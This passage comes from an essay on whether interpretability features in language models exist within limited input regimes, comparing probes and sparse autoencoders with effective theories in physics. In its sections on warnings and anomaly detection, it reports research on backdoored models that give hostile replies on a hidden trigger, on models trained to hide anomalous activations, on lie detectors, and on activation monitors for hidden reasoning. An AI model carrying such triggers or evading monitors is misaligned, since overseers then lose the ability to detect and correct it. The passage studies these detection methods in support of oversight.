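If the network represented $f$ more strongly than $e$, the first probe would have got worse on opposite day, but its scores would not have reversed. In this simple model, a reversal is therefore a sign that the first probe was mostly reading something other than factuality, and that the refitted probe reads a different feature. The refitted probe also cannot be reading only $e$ and $d$, because a weighted sum of the two would have to rise with $e$ on ordinary days and fall with $e$ on opposite day, and no fixed weight on $e$ does both.

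*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applies this argument to models dealing with allies and rivals. In the later layers, a probe fitted only to dealings with allies ranked statements to rivals in reverse, while a probe fitted to both ranked them correctly. In the last layer of four models, the cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.53–0.59, so the second direction was neither the first nor its reverse. In some of these experiments the prompt stated the truth outright, so the second probe may only have read a copy of it. When the models had to infer the truth, the second probe was at chance up to layer 16. It did better in later layers, but its best scores in two evaluations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were 0.87 and 0.96.

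Even if one direction works on every kind of input, the network may not have one general feature. Suppose the network represents the truth of scientific statements with the first number in the activation and the truth of legal statements with the second, and each number is 0 for the other subject. The direction (1, 1) will then separate true statements from false ones in both subjects, although the network has two separate features and may never add them.

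Ying and colleagues looked for such differences by separating general truth directions from specific ones. They fitted a probe to several kinds of truth together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until they had several general directions. They then fitted probes to each kind of truth separately, using what was left of the activations. The general directions worked for all kinds, while each specific direction worked for its own kind but was near chance for the others.

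Ying and colleagues next added these directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered factual questions, and measured the change in the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and an incorrect one. The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. This suggests that the general direction may be only a sum of specific features, useful for reading the network but not used by the network itself. However, the effects are small, and they point out that a test of factual knowledge favours directions fitted to factual statements.

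A jointly fitted probe can therefore have a wide regime if we claim only that it carries information about truth. To claim that the network represents truth as one feature throughout that regime, we also need evidence that changes along the probe's direction have similar effects in each part of the regime. We don't have this evidence for the refitted factuality probe, even for ordinary questions and opposite day.

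### Probes that transfer

The harmful-intent probe worked almost perfectly on new jailbreaks, and several truth probes have also transferred well, so it would be wrong to conclude that probes usually fail on new inputs. Ying and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and statements about ethical behaviour. A probe fitted to any one of these worked well on the others. But the same probes were barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user.

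A probe fitted to statements made while the model was pretending to be dishonest had an AUC of only 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. This resembles the opposite-day reversal, but in a different model. A probe fitted to all the datasets together, however, worked on all of them. Cho and colleagues also found that, for five instruction-tuned models, fitting to several datasets raised the average AUC on held-out datasets from 0.39–0.66 to 0.73–0.91. Older GPT-2 models gained almost nothing.

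Some probes transfer only in certain layers. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a truth probe to plain text and tested it on statements in chat format. At layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUC of 0.92, close to the 0.98 of a probe fitted to the chat format. At layers 24 to 30, it performed at chance. So we can't always state the range of layers and the range of inputs separately, because a direction may work on new inputs only in some of the layers where it works on the original ones.

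Other successes are more limited. *Rift* (2026) reports that a lie detector fitted to geography also had an AUC of 1.0 for science and history, but there were only 12 facts in each subject and the model had just 1.5 billion weights. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies how models decide whether to speak up in a group conversation. A probe fitted to three-line summaries was near chance on the full conversations, so the direction it had found did not transfer. But repeating the analysis with full conversations gave broadly the same pattern, with the decision much easier to read after the model had reasoned about it.

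Training can also change how well a probe transfers. Ying and colleagues fitted probes to ordinary truths in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on answers meant to please the user. The AUC was 0.74 for the model before chat training and 0.62 after it. The schema for a feature claim therefore includes the exact version of the model.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on one kind of lie and tests them on others, using Liars' Bench, a dataset for testing lie detectors (Kretschmar et al., 2025). In the training data, a reply counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right, which separates lying from ignorance. The tests include models that deny knowing something because the user has admitted to a harmful purpose, and models that claim the opposite of how they normally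 describe themselves. If a probe detected some of these lies and missed others, we could state its regime as the kinds of lie it detects, and ask which of the four verdicts explains each failure.

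## Whether the limits of a feature can be known before it fails

When a feature claim fails on some inputs, such as the chakra questions in the middle of a conversation about chakras, an effective realist can reply that those inputs lie outside the claim's regime. One objection is that the same reply is available whenever any claim fails.

### The circularity objection

1. A feature claim is true or false only relative to a regime.
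2. If the claim fails on an input, an effective realist may place that input outside the regime.
3. If nothing else restricts the regime, it shrinks to the set of inputs on which the claim succeeds.
4. Every feature claim succeeds on some set of inputs.
5. So every feature claim is true in its regime, and effective realism about features rules nothing out.

The fourth step is hard to deny. Suppose we choose a direction at random and claim that it represents whether a text is about cooking. We score 1,000 texts, half of them about cooking, and count a positive score as "cooking". About 500 of the answers will be right by chance. If we define the regime as those 500 texts, the claim has no errors, although the direction has nothing to do with cooking.

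To avoid this conclusion, an effective realist has to restrict the second step. First, we must state the regime before the test. This excludes the 500 lucky texts, but we could still announce in advance that the claim covers "all inputs on which a positive score goes with cooking". So we must also describe the regime in terms other than the claim's success.

A list of the texts used to fit a probe would meet both requirements. But if each activation has 5,000 numbers, a linear probe can normally fit any labels for 1,000 texts, even labels assigned by tossing a coin. The regime must therefore include cases not used to fit the probe. A probe fitted to coin-toss labels would almost certainly fail to predict new ones, because the chance of guessing at least 90 out of 100 correctly is less than one in $10^{16}$.

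An effective realist may narrow a feature's regime after a failure, but the original claim then counts as false, and the narrower one needs new tests. If someone had claimed that the first factuality probe worked on all yes/no questions about science, the "opposite day" experiment would have refuted the claim.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) gives an example of a test that meets these requirements. The researchers fitted probes to 28 datasets, tested them on a 29th, and repeated this with each dataset left out in turn. The best type of probe had an average AUC of 0.918 on the omitted datasets, compared with 0.998 on data like its training data. The researchers also measured accuracy without adjusting the probe's threshold to each new dataset, because otherwise the result would have depended on the adjustment as well as the probe.

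### What physicists can calculate

These requirements make a regime legitimate, but they do not help us find where it ends. In physics, the theory itself can help us find the limit, so effective theories partly meet Stanford's demand. In Rivat's version of Newtonian gravity, for example, the growing corrections show roughly where the theory will fail. We can also define the regime without circularity, because we can measure a distance without knowing whether the theory's predictions are correct at that distance.

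A probe has no such series of corrections, and nothing in its weights shows for which activations its score is meaningless.

Success on the original inputs is not a reliable guide to a feature's limits either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies classifiers that use data from several sources when the relationship between source and label changes. Across five runs with different seeds, accuracy on the worst-handled group in the original data did not predict worst-group accuracy after the shift. A number describing the shift did predict it, roughly linearly. This is close to what an effective realist needs, because researchers can calculate the number without knowing how well the classifier performs. But to find this relationship, they first have to run a stress test in which the classifier performs badly.

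For most changes of input, nobody has a number like this. The alternative is a warning, a quantity that we can calculate for a new input without knowing the right answer and that is meant to be high when the claim is likely to fail. If we fix a threshold in advance, the inputs with a warning below it form a regime that meets all the requirements. This regime is useful only if the warning predicts failure.

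### Unfamiliar activations

An obvious candidate is how unusual the activations are. The faithfulness gap that Lim and colleagues bound describes whole batches of inputs, but other statistics apply to a single input. The most common is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation on the home inputs and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. The formula measures distance in units of the usual variation. Suppose activations have two independent components with standard deviations of 5 and 0.5. An activation 5 away from the average along the first component is at distance 1, while one 5 away along the second is at distance 10.

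An input can be unfamiliar in ways that do not affect a feature, and a feature's meaning can change even when the input looks familiar. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found evidence of such a change in probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes fitted to one kind of task did worse on another, but probes fitted and tested on the same kind did well. The information was therefore still present, but its relationship to correctness seemed to have changed.

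A warning calculated only from the activation at one layer cannot distinguish a factual answer in one context from a false answer in another if the activation is the same in both. To tell them apart, the warning would have to use other information, such as activations at other layers or earlier tokens.

### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use SAEs at several layers to detect unfamiliar images. They studied two networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. After training the SAEs, they calculated the average list of coefficients for each class at each layer. For a new image, they take the class that the network predicts and compare the image's coefficients with that class's average:

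$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{l \in L} \cos\big(z_l, \mu_{\hat{c},l}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the set of layers, $z_l$ is the image's list of coefficients at layer $l$, and $\mu_{\hat{c},l}$ is the average list for the predicted class. An image with a low $S$ counts as unfamiliar.

The table shows results for the transformer. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts if we set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ones.

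| Unfamiliar images | AUC | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.986 | 3.5% |
| chest X-rays (COVID) | 0.981 | 7.7% |
| surface textures (Textures) | 0.953 | 20.2% |
| objects outside the 1,000 classes (NINCO) | 0.873 | 47.8% |
| classes similar to those in ImageNet (SSB-Hard) | 0.726 | 83.8% |

The detector's average AUC over eight datasets was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven rival methods. On the other, convolutional network, its lead was only 0.896 to 0.893. The detector is therefore good at detecting images very unlike ordinary photographs, such as X-rays, but it misses most images that are only slightly unfamiliar. The range of inputs over which a feature claim holds may well end among these slightly unfamiliar images.

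Karmacharya and colleagues also labelled the SAE entries and had a language model judge whether the labels of the most active entries fitted each image. The labels fitted ordinary images more often than unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the labels become less accurate outside the home data. But they compared groups of images, so we cannot tell from this result whether a low $S$ predicts a wrong label on a particular image.

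For language models, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, propose an "energy score" that combines two signs of unfamiliarity:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the SAE's error on the activation $x$, divided by the typical error $s$. In the second term, $z_i$ is the coefficient of entry $i$ and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which that entry is active. An entry active on 1% of examples adds 4.6 times its coefficient, while one active on half of them adds nothing. Because the score sums over the whole dictionary, it changes little when the SAE is retrained with a different seed.

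One test used a small model trained only on simple stories without typos. When half the words contained a typo, the average score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. When a fifth of the words contained one, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text. Yet typos in only 5% of the words of exam questions reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%.

On texts with typos in a fifth of the words, the correlation between the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance was below 0.09 in absolute value. All these texts had the same share of typos, which would hide any agreement about how damaged a text is. Still, the two scores rank the same texts in almost unrelated ways, so "distance from the home inputs" is not yet one well-defined quantity. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that a powerful autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs accurately, and recommends against treating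 a low reconstruction error as a low probability that something is wrong.

### Disagreement between explainers

Fitting several explainers independently and checking whether they agree may also give warning of a failure. Two directions can give identical scores on every home activation and very different scores on a new one, as (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) did in the earlier example. The disagreement shows that the home inputs did not determine the new score.

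In *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) calculate a probability distribution over probes instead of fitting many probes. This lets them distinguish a concept that is fuzzy for the model from one for which the probe has too few examples. Their uncertainty measures detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as older methods.

Most of the evidence for this kind of warning concerns whole classifiers. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that two classifiers that differ only in their random seed or the order of their training data agree on a share of familiar test inputs about equal to their accuracy. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so it could reveal a drop in accuracy before anyone has checked the answers. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.926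 on artistic versions of ImageNet classes and 0.979 on microscope images of cells. But according to the survey, the relationship fails under some distribution shifts. Agreement is also used to estimate average accuracy, and does not identify which inputs a classifier gets wrong.

SAEs present a different difficulty, because they often disagree even on the kind of data they were trained on. Paulo and Belrose found that two large SAEs may share only 30% of their entries. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of stable entries fell from about 64% with 64 active entries per activation to almost zero with 256. By contrast, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match between dictionaries of only 15 entries.

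We could start with entries that reappear when the dictionary is retrained on the same data with other seeds, then check whether the matched entries still respond to the same inputs on other data. The first step may not require many training runs, since *Neighbor Crowding* predicts which entries are stable from a single run with an AUC of 0.869. Nobody seems to have tested whether the second step predicts that an entry's label will fail.

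Researchers can also check whether a model's answer changes when a question is rephrased. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) tests monitors that predict whether a hint has affected a model's answer. Every predictor did worse on questions where rephrasing changed the model's answer, and the AUC of one was up to 0.275 lower. Rephrasing is easy and needs no labels, so it is a practical way to identify questions that are harder for the monitor, though it does not give a clear boundary between where the monitor works and where it fails.

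### Whether the usual reason still applies

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to find out whether a network produced its output for an unusual reason, whereas all the methods above look for unusual inputs or unstable readings. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, using the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will record in a vault containing a diamond. Normally, the model predicts an image of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the model may predict exactly the same image for a different reason.

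The plan is to explain why the model makes its usual predictions on trusted examples, then check whether that explanation also covers a new input. The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes this check as a prediction. If the features that explain the model's good performance on trusted data also predict its performance on the new input, nothing is anomalous. If they do not, we should flag the input.

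ARC's plan would suit an effective realist well, because the explanation of why a direction tracks factuality in its original setting would also determine the range of conditions in which it does so, much as a physical theory determines its own range of validity. But when ARC proposed the plan, it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and it thought explanations might be too hard to find. The experiments so far use simpler substitutes for them.

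In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They fitted anomaly detectors to easy questions with Alice-like names and tested them on harder questions with new names from both groups. The best detector had an average AUC of 0.936 for Mistral 7B, but 0.791 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's averages were below 0.8 on every dataset except arithmetic, and many were close to chance. No detector worked for all models and tasks, and trying several did not help much because they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

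A newer method does much better on a different test. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how its loss changes on trusted examples and on the new input. If the model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, the losses should rise and fall together. Their basic score is an average correlation:

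$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

Here $z_i$ are the trusted examples, $\hat{y}$ is the unchanged model's answer to $x$, and $w$ are the changed weights. Suppose three changes to the weights alter the loss on a trusted example by 1, 0 and −1. An input whose loss changes by 2, 0 and −2 has a correlation of 1 with that example. An input whose loss changes by 1, −2 and 1 has a correlation of 0 and looks anomalous.

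Keenan and colleagues tested their method on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave as an attacker wants. In one case, Gemma 2 2B gave a hostile reply whenever a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The method detected this with an AUC of 0.982, while the best competing method scored 0.761 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, barely better than chance. The method still had an AUC of 1.000 when they trained a model to make its activations look normal.

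The method needs many runs of the model for each input, and it needs trusted examples that the model answers correctly for the right reasons. The second requirement brings back part of the original problem, because if we have misidentified what a direction represents in those examples, its label will be wrong even for a new input that matches their mechanism perfectly.

### A conversation that changes only some readings

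The chakras conversation that Lampinen and colleagues used is a demanding test for any warning, because it reversed the probe's scores for chakra questions but not for general ones. A good warning should therefore be high for the chakra questions and low for the general ones, and also low after the science-fiction story, which hardly changed the scores. Nobody seems to have tried these detectors on such conversations, so what follows is inference.

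A detector that averages over inputs could easily miss the reversal. Suppose the warning is 1 for general questions and 3 for chakra questions, and the alarm threshold is 2. A batch of 90 general questions and 10 chakra questions averages 1.2, so there is no alarm. If a batch had enough chakra questions to set off the alarm, we would wrongly discard the readings for its general questions too. Averaging over layers, as Karmacharya and colleagues do, could similarly dilute a change at the layer where we read the feature.

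Scoring each question separately avoids this but may not be enough. The general questions follow the same strange conversation as the chakra questions, so both could look unfamiliar, as could a ten-page story about a civilization inside the Sun. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might then flag all three when only one flag is justified.

Comparing probes would probably catch the failure on "opposite day" but miss the one after the long conversations. On "opposite day", the first factuality probe reversed and the refitted one did not, so their disagreement would have revealed a problem. After the long conversations, Lampinen and colleagues got similar results with both probes. On the chakra questions, the two would mostly agree and both be wrong. Contrast-consistent search also usually did worse than chance on questions about a conversation's topic, so adding it to the comparison might not help.

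Mechanistic anomaly detection targets the right distinction. One test case ARC suggests is a story character who answers a factual question wrongly, either because the model does not know the answer or because it represents the character as ignorant or lying. Keenan and colleagues report that their method could separate the mechanisms behind the personas of quirky models like those Johnston and colleagues studied.

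But their explanation of why the method works may not apply to role-play. They argue that because a backdoor must leave normal answers unaffected, it must depend on weight changes that those answers are insensitive to. A model learns to play roles during ordinary training, and it may use much of the same machinery when it answers as a helpful assistant. If so, the reversal could result from the model's ordinary mechanisms working normally.

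We could find out fairly directly by calculating each warning separately for every question, with and without the conversation, and measuring how well it distinguishes the readings that reversed from those that did not. In Keenan and colleagues' method, we could replace the loss on the model's answer with the probe's score, since the calculation works for any number that depends on the weights. This would test whether the score still arises in the usual way, which is closer to what a feature claim is about.

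### Acting on an imperfect warning

Even a good warning needs a threshold, and there may be no safe one. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a way to handle this problem in models that control robots. Researchers set the highest acceptable rate of false alarms and the share of failures that the probe must detect in time. A statistical procedure then uses calibration data to test whether any threshold can meet both targets, with at most a 10% risk of wrongly approving one. If none can, the procedure abstains. On tasks outside the calibration data, the targets held in far more runs than with two other methods, although the procedure's guarantee does not strictly extend to such tasks.

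An effective realist could adopt the same policy and make no claim about a feature where the evidence cannot support a stated error rate. This is a problem when people need an answer anyway, as they do when they use internal readings to supervise a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already runs monitors built on such readings. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that these monitors are becoming more important because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But the team does not yet consider the monitors reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

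## Whether a feature confined to a regime counts as real

Suppose that we know where a feature claim holds and never use it anywhere else. An instrumentalist can approve of everything we do and still deny that the feature is more than a convenient way of talking. Effective realists have to show that it is reasonable to believe in a feature within its regime, and that believing in it differs from finding it useful. Their argument, adapted from Porter Williams's case for effective theories in physics, would go roughly like this:

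1. If several independent methods find the same feature within a regime, it probably belongs to the network and not to the methods.
2. The feature is compatible with whatever exists in other regimes and at other scales.
3. We can say what the feature is without relying on anything outside its regime.
4. To believe in the feature is to believe more than that it is useful.
5. The success of claims about the feature is good evidence for this stronger belief.
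6. So we should believe in features that are robust and successful within their regimes.

Philosophers of physics have raised problems for a counterpart of each of the first five steps.

### Comparing only linear descriptions

When physicists use the renormalization group to calculate which features are robust, they compare only a chosen set of theories, typically those with the same fields and symmetries but different interaction strengths. According to *Challenges to Effective Realism* (2019), the philosopher Laura Ruetsche worries that this set might be incomplete. If the true short-distance theory lies outside it, the calculation does not show that the particles we call robust would survive in that theory.

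*Challenges to Effective Realism* answers partly with evidence from physics and partly with constraints on the set of theories. Weinberg's result about quantum theories at low energies seems to help, though it assumes that the unknown theory is a quantum theory. Rivat adds that small correction terms in an effective theory can imitate the long-distance effects of unknown physics, but accepts that this does not rule out a successor with radically different content. So robustness is good evidence against the alternatives physicists have compared, and weaker evidence against the rest.

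The objection is stronger for features because the methods researchers compare are so similar. Linear probes, contrast-consistent search, SAEs and crosscoders all look for directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses an SAE is already committed to the theory that features are linear and rarely active. Choosing a type of SAE adds further assumptions. For example, TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients, which makes sense only if a feature is rarely both weak and important.

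Suppose that a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and works out which day comes three days after Tuesday by rotating the point through three sevenths of a circle. We can describe how it adds zero to six days with one rule if we use the circle, but we need a table of 49 results if we treat the days as seven unrelated directions. An SAE with seven entries, one pointing at each day, can describe every activation exactly with a single coefficient of 1, whereas an exact description that combined several directions of length 1 would need coefficients that add up to more than 1. Every successful training run would therefore find the same seven entries, whatever the seed, but this agreement wouldn't establish that the network has seven separate features.

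One of the seven directions would still represent Tuesday, and we would only have to give up the claim that the network computes with seven separate items. Similarly, the discovery that hadrons are made of quarks did not show that hadrons don't exist. An effective realist can accept the objection for claims about the units a network computes with, but reply that claims about which properties it represents are less vulnerable to it.

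### When the methods disagree

Independent methods do not always agree, even in physics. Dougherty's *Effective and selective realisms* discusses quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electric charge, whose predictions have proved correct to one part in ten billion. If physicists apply a simple energy cutoff to this theory, the probabilities of the possible outcomes of a collision no longer add up to 100%, even at low energies. Treating the number of dimensions as a variable avoids this problem. So an effective realist needs a reason other than convenience to exclude the simple cutoff when comparing methods.

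The trouble comes from a redundancy in the mathematics. Physicists describe the electromagnetic field with a quantity called the potential, and many different potentials describe the same physical situation. Only some of these contain very short ripples, so a cutoff on short ripples treats equivalent descriptions differently.

Dougherty distinguishes two kinds of effective realist, who respond to this differently. Conservatives first interpret the mathematics literally and then decide which parts of it to believe. They can reject the cutoff as inconsistent, but they have no positive account of what the theory describes until there is a new version without redundant potentials. Radicals decide what each piece of mathematics represents by looking at how physicists use it. They can keep an explicit record of which potentials are equivalent and impose the cutoff in a way that respects those equivalences.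 Dougherty prefers the radical version but admits that it is underdeveloped and might not yield a unique interpretation.

SAEs have a similar, simple redundancy. A coefficient of 2 on a direction of length 1 adds the same amount to the approximation as a coefficient of 1 on a direction of length 2. But the sparsity penalty depends only on the coefficients, so the description with the longer direction has half the penalty. Unless researchers limit the lengths, training can keep lowering the penalty by stretching the directions. Two SAEs with different limits would have different coefficients, but we could reasonably ignore this disagreement because only the product of coefficient and direction affects the approximation.

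Dictionaries that change with the seed are a harder case. A conservative would treat each entry as a claim that something exists in the network, then keep the entries that reappear. A radical could say that the unstable entries together describe a region of activation space and were never separate claims. Gerasimov and colleagues did find roughly the same region in every run, so this reading preserves something true from the unstable part of the dictionary. But radicals could too easily decide after every disagreement that the conflicting parts had never represented anything. They therefore need to say in advance what they take an SAE to represent, just as they need to state a regime before testing it.

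### Newton's force and rival labels

In Newton's theory, an apple falls because a force pulls on it, whereas in general relativity gravity is not a force and the apple's path reflects the curvature of spacetime. Juha Saatsi, whose objection Ladyman and Lorenzetti discuss, argues that this conflict is a problem for anyone who believes in whatever explains the phenomena in an effective theory. Both theories succeed in their domains, so such a person seems committed to believing both that there is a gravitational force and that there is not.

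Katie Robertson and Alastair Wilson reply that we should first restrict the old theory to the domain where it holds, and keep its entities only if they still have a role in our best current explanations. On this view, Newtonian forces are higher-level entities, like viruses and gases, and are compatible with curved spacetime. Ladyman and Lorenzetti accept most of this but prefer to talk about scales rather than levels. They point out that Newton's equation for gravity is the low-energy limit of Einstein's, and hold that each kind of gravitation exists at its own scale.

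Neither reply completely removes the conflict, because general relativity also applies to apples. At the Earth's surface, relativistic corrections are only about one part in a billion, so the two theories predict nearly the same motion for the apple, but they still differ on whether a force acts on it. Ladyman's treatment of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released, suggests a better reply. Phlogiston doesn't exist, but the chemists were right that burning and breathing are the same kind of process, and that smelting ore with charcoal is the reverse kind. A realist can believe in this structure without believing in phlogiston.

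For features, a similar conflict arises over the factuality direction. One researcher might say that it represents factuality on ordinary science questions. Another might say that it represents what the current character treats as true, because this label also fits the role-play results. The second label applies to ordinary questions too, so restricting "factuality" to those questions does not resolve the conflict. Scale-relative existence does not resolve it either, since both researchers are describing the same direction at the same layer and level of detail.

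Treating these labels as Ladyman treats phlogiston seems the most defensible response. Scores along the direction separate factual from false answers on ordinary questions, and this will remain true whichever label turns out to be better. But the belief that the direction represents factuality, rather than something that usually coincides with it, could still prove false.

Scale relativity is more helpful when the descriptions differ in how fine-grained they are. For example, if we can derive a small SAE's entry for base64 from the finer-grained entries of a larger one, we can believe in all of them.

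### What we believe in when we believe in a feature

Realists need to say what they believe in, and Rivat argues that this is surprisingly hard for effective quantum field theories. The obvious candidates all have problems:

- A continuous field fails the validity condition, because it has properties at arbitrarily short distances.
- A lattice field avoids this, but different lattices give the same predictions, and we have no reason to choose one.
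- Particles, understood as patterns in a field, can mix with one another when physicists change the scale of description.
- An empiricist can accept James Fraser's correlation functions as a summary of what we would measure, and strictly speaking they also depend on how physicists write the theory.

If a feature is a direction in activation space, it assigns a score to every possible activation, including those that no input in the regime produces. If it is an entry in a learned dictionary, it often depends on the random seed used in training. Identifying the feature with a list of scores for the inputs in the regime avoids both problems, but instrumentalists also accept that such a list exists, so accepting it doesn't make someone a realist about features.

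Rivat tentatively suggests making truth relative to scale, so that "the field is continuous" could be true relative to long distances. Feature claims may not need such a drastic change, because we can leave out the part of a direction that the regime does not determine. For example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) give the same scores if the activation's third coordinate is zero for every input in $D$. We can then believe what the two directions share, which is how the score depends on the first two coordinates. This tells us more than a list of scores would, because it also determines the score for new combinations of those coordinates. Activations rarely stay exactly within such a plane, so we would have to decide how much variation outside it to ignore.

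A continuous activation space is an idealization, since computers store activations with finite precision. One common 16-bit format, for example, leaves gaps of 1/128 between neighbouring numbers from 1 to 2. The infinity in this idealization is not a problem in itself, because we can run the network with more precise numbers and measure how much changes. Physicists have no such direct check on what a field does at arbitrarily short distances.

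Chen raises a related problem about the background spacetime that physicists' effective theories all refer to. This spacetime contains arbitrarily small regions, which the validity condition gives us reason not to believe in. But the background is the same whatever cutoff physicists choose, and an account of how electrons move would be incomplete without it. Deleting all distances below some minimum does not solve the problem, because two points too close together to have a distance between them can still have slightly different distances to a third point, and this difference can be smaller than the minimum.

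Activation space is the corresponding background for features. Most of its points are activations that no text produces, but this is a mild problem. The later layers would compute an output for any activation we inserted, so we do not have to infer that the space extends beyond the regime.

The geometry of the activation space is more troublesome. SAEs minimize a distance in this space, and researchers compare directions by the angles between them. Suppose we multiplied the first number in every activation by ten and divided the weights that multiply this number by ten. If we ignore the steps that normalize the length of an activation, the network would behave as before, but the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) would shrink from 45 degrees to about 6. So we should treat the angle between two features as a fact about the network only if something in the network, such as those normalizing steps,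 depends on it.

### Believing in a feature and using it

Ruetsche also argues that effective realism may not differ from van Fraassen's empiricism. An empiricist can use a theory throughout its domain and reason as if its particles exist, without believing in them. Ladyman and Lorenzetti think this objection succeeds against the views of Porter Williams and James Fraser as they stand. They propose adding realism about modal structure, meaning facts about what is possible and what would happen in other circumstances. On their view, results that do not depend on the cutoff describe this structure, which exists whether or not anyone uses the theory.

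This remedy is easy to apply to features. If we say that removing a direction would change a model's answer, we can remove it and check. The weights determine the outcome of every such experiment, including those that nobody will ever run. But an empiricist can check these outcomes too, so a realist and an empiricist who agree on them would still disagree only about what the direction represents.

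This dispute affects what one would have learned from the "opposite day" experiment on the first factuality probe. An instrumentalist would have learned only that the probe had a limit, while a realist who thought the direction represented factuality would have learned that this belief was probably false, even for the ordinary questions on which the probe worked.

Ladyman and Lorenzetti also offer a criterion for what exists, which they take from Ladyman and Don Ross's work. It develops an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. To exist is to be a real pattern, and a pattern is real if and only if it meets two conditions:

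1. It is projectible from at least one physically possible perspective. In other words, someone in that position could use it to predict cases beyond those already observed.
2. It encodes information about at least one structure $S$ of events or entities more efficiently than a bit-map of $S$, which lists everything item by item. In addition, from at least one of the perspectives that make the pattern projectible, there is some aspect of $S$ that nobody can track without recovering this encoding.

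Suppose that the factuality probe is right about 90% of new answers from its regime, half of which are factual. The pattern is then projectible for anyone who can read the activations at the probe's layer. To test for efficiency, we can imagine that this person wants to record which answers are factual. A full list takes one bit per answer. With the probe, it is enough to record its mistakes, which takes about

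$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47$$

bits per answer and so saves 0.53. But we also have to record the probe. Writing down 5,000 weights with 16 bits each takes 80,000 bits, so this method saves space only for more than about 150,000 answers. It is cheaper to store the labels of the examples that we fitted the probe to, say 300 bits, and a program that fits it again. For 20,000 answers, the probe saves about 10,600 bits, which leaves room for a program of over 1,000 characters. The pattern therefore passes this part of the test if its regime is reasonably large. It probably also passes the last part, since someone who could read only this layer and did not know the facts might have to find this direction, or an equivalent one, to tell which answers were factual.

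So the factuality direction is probably a real pattern in Gemma's activations, but only within its regime, because it does not extend to chakra questions after the chakras conversation. Even within that regime, the direction may track "the answer that the context calls for" rather than "the factual answer", since both pick out the same answers on ordinary questions and so pass the same test.

A refined version of the criterion replaces the number of bits with logical depth, which is roughly the running time of a program that we cannot make much shorter. It also excludes a pattern if a simpler real pattern already supports the same predictions. This might exclude factuality in favor of a label that also covered role-play. Neither version requires that the network use the pattern, so we would still need interventions to show that the direction meets Harding's conditions for a representation.

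Butterfield, speaking in Vienna in June 2026, sees no need for a new kind of realism, because an object can exist objectively and permanently even if it is not fundamental and our language for it is vague. The Australian outback exists, for example, though nobody has decided exactly where it begins. Butterfield therefore considers effective field theories compatible with ordinary scientific realism but "old news" for it, and thinks they leave open whether the world consists of fields or particles. If this is right, a feature confined to a regime with vague boundaries poses no special philosophical problem, and whether it exists is an ordinary scientific question, like the structure of insulin, which Butterfield regards as permanently established.

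Butterfield also thinks that realists worry too much about abandoned theories. Past scientists usually distinguished what they had firmly established from what they conjectured or used as a heuristic, and few of the established results have been overturned. This is less reassuring for interpretability, because a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues suggests that researchers in the field often word their claims in ways that blur this distinction.

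### Whether success would otherwise be a miracle

The best-known argument for scientific realism is the no-miracles argument. Dougherty quotes Hilary Putnam's version, that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

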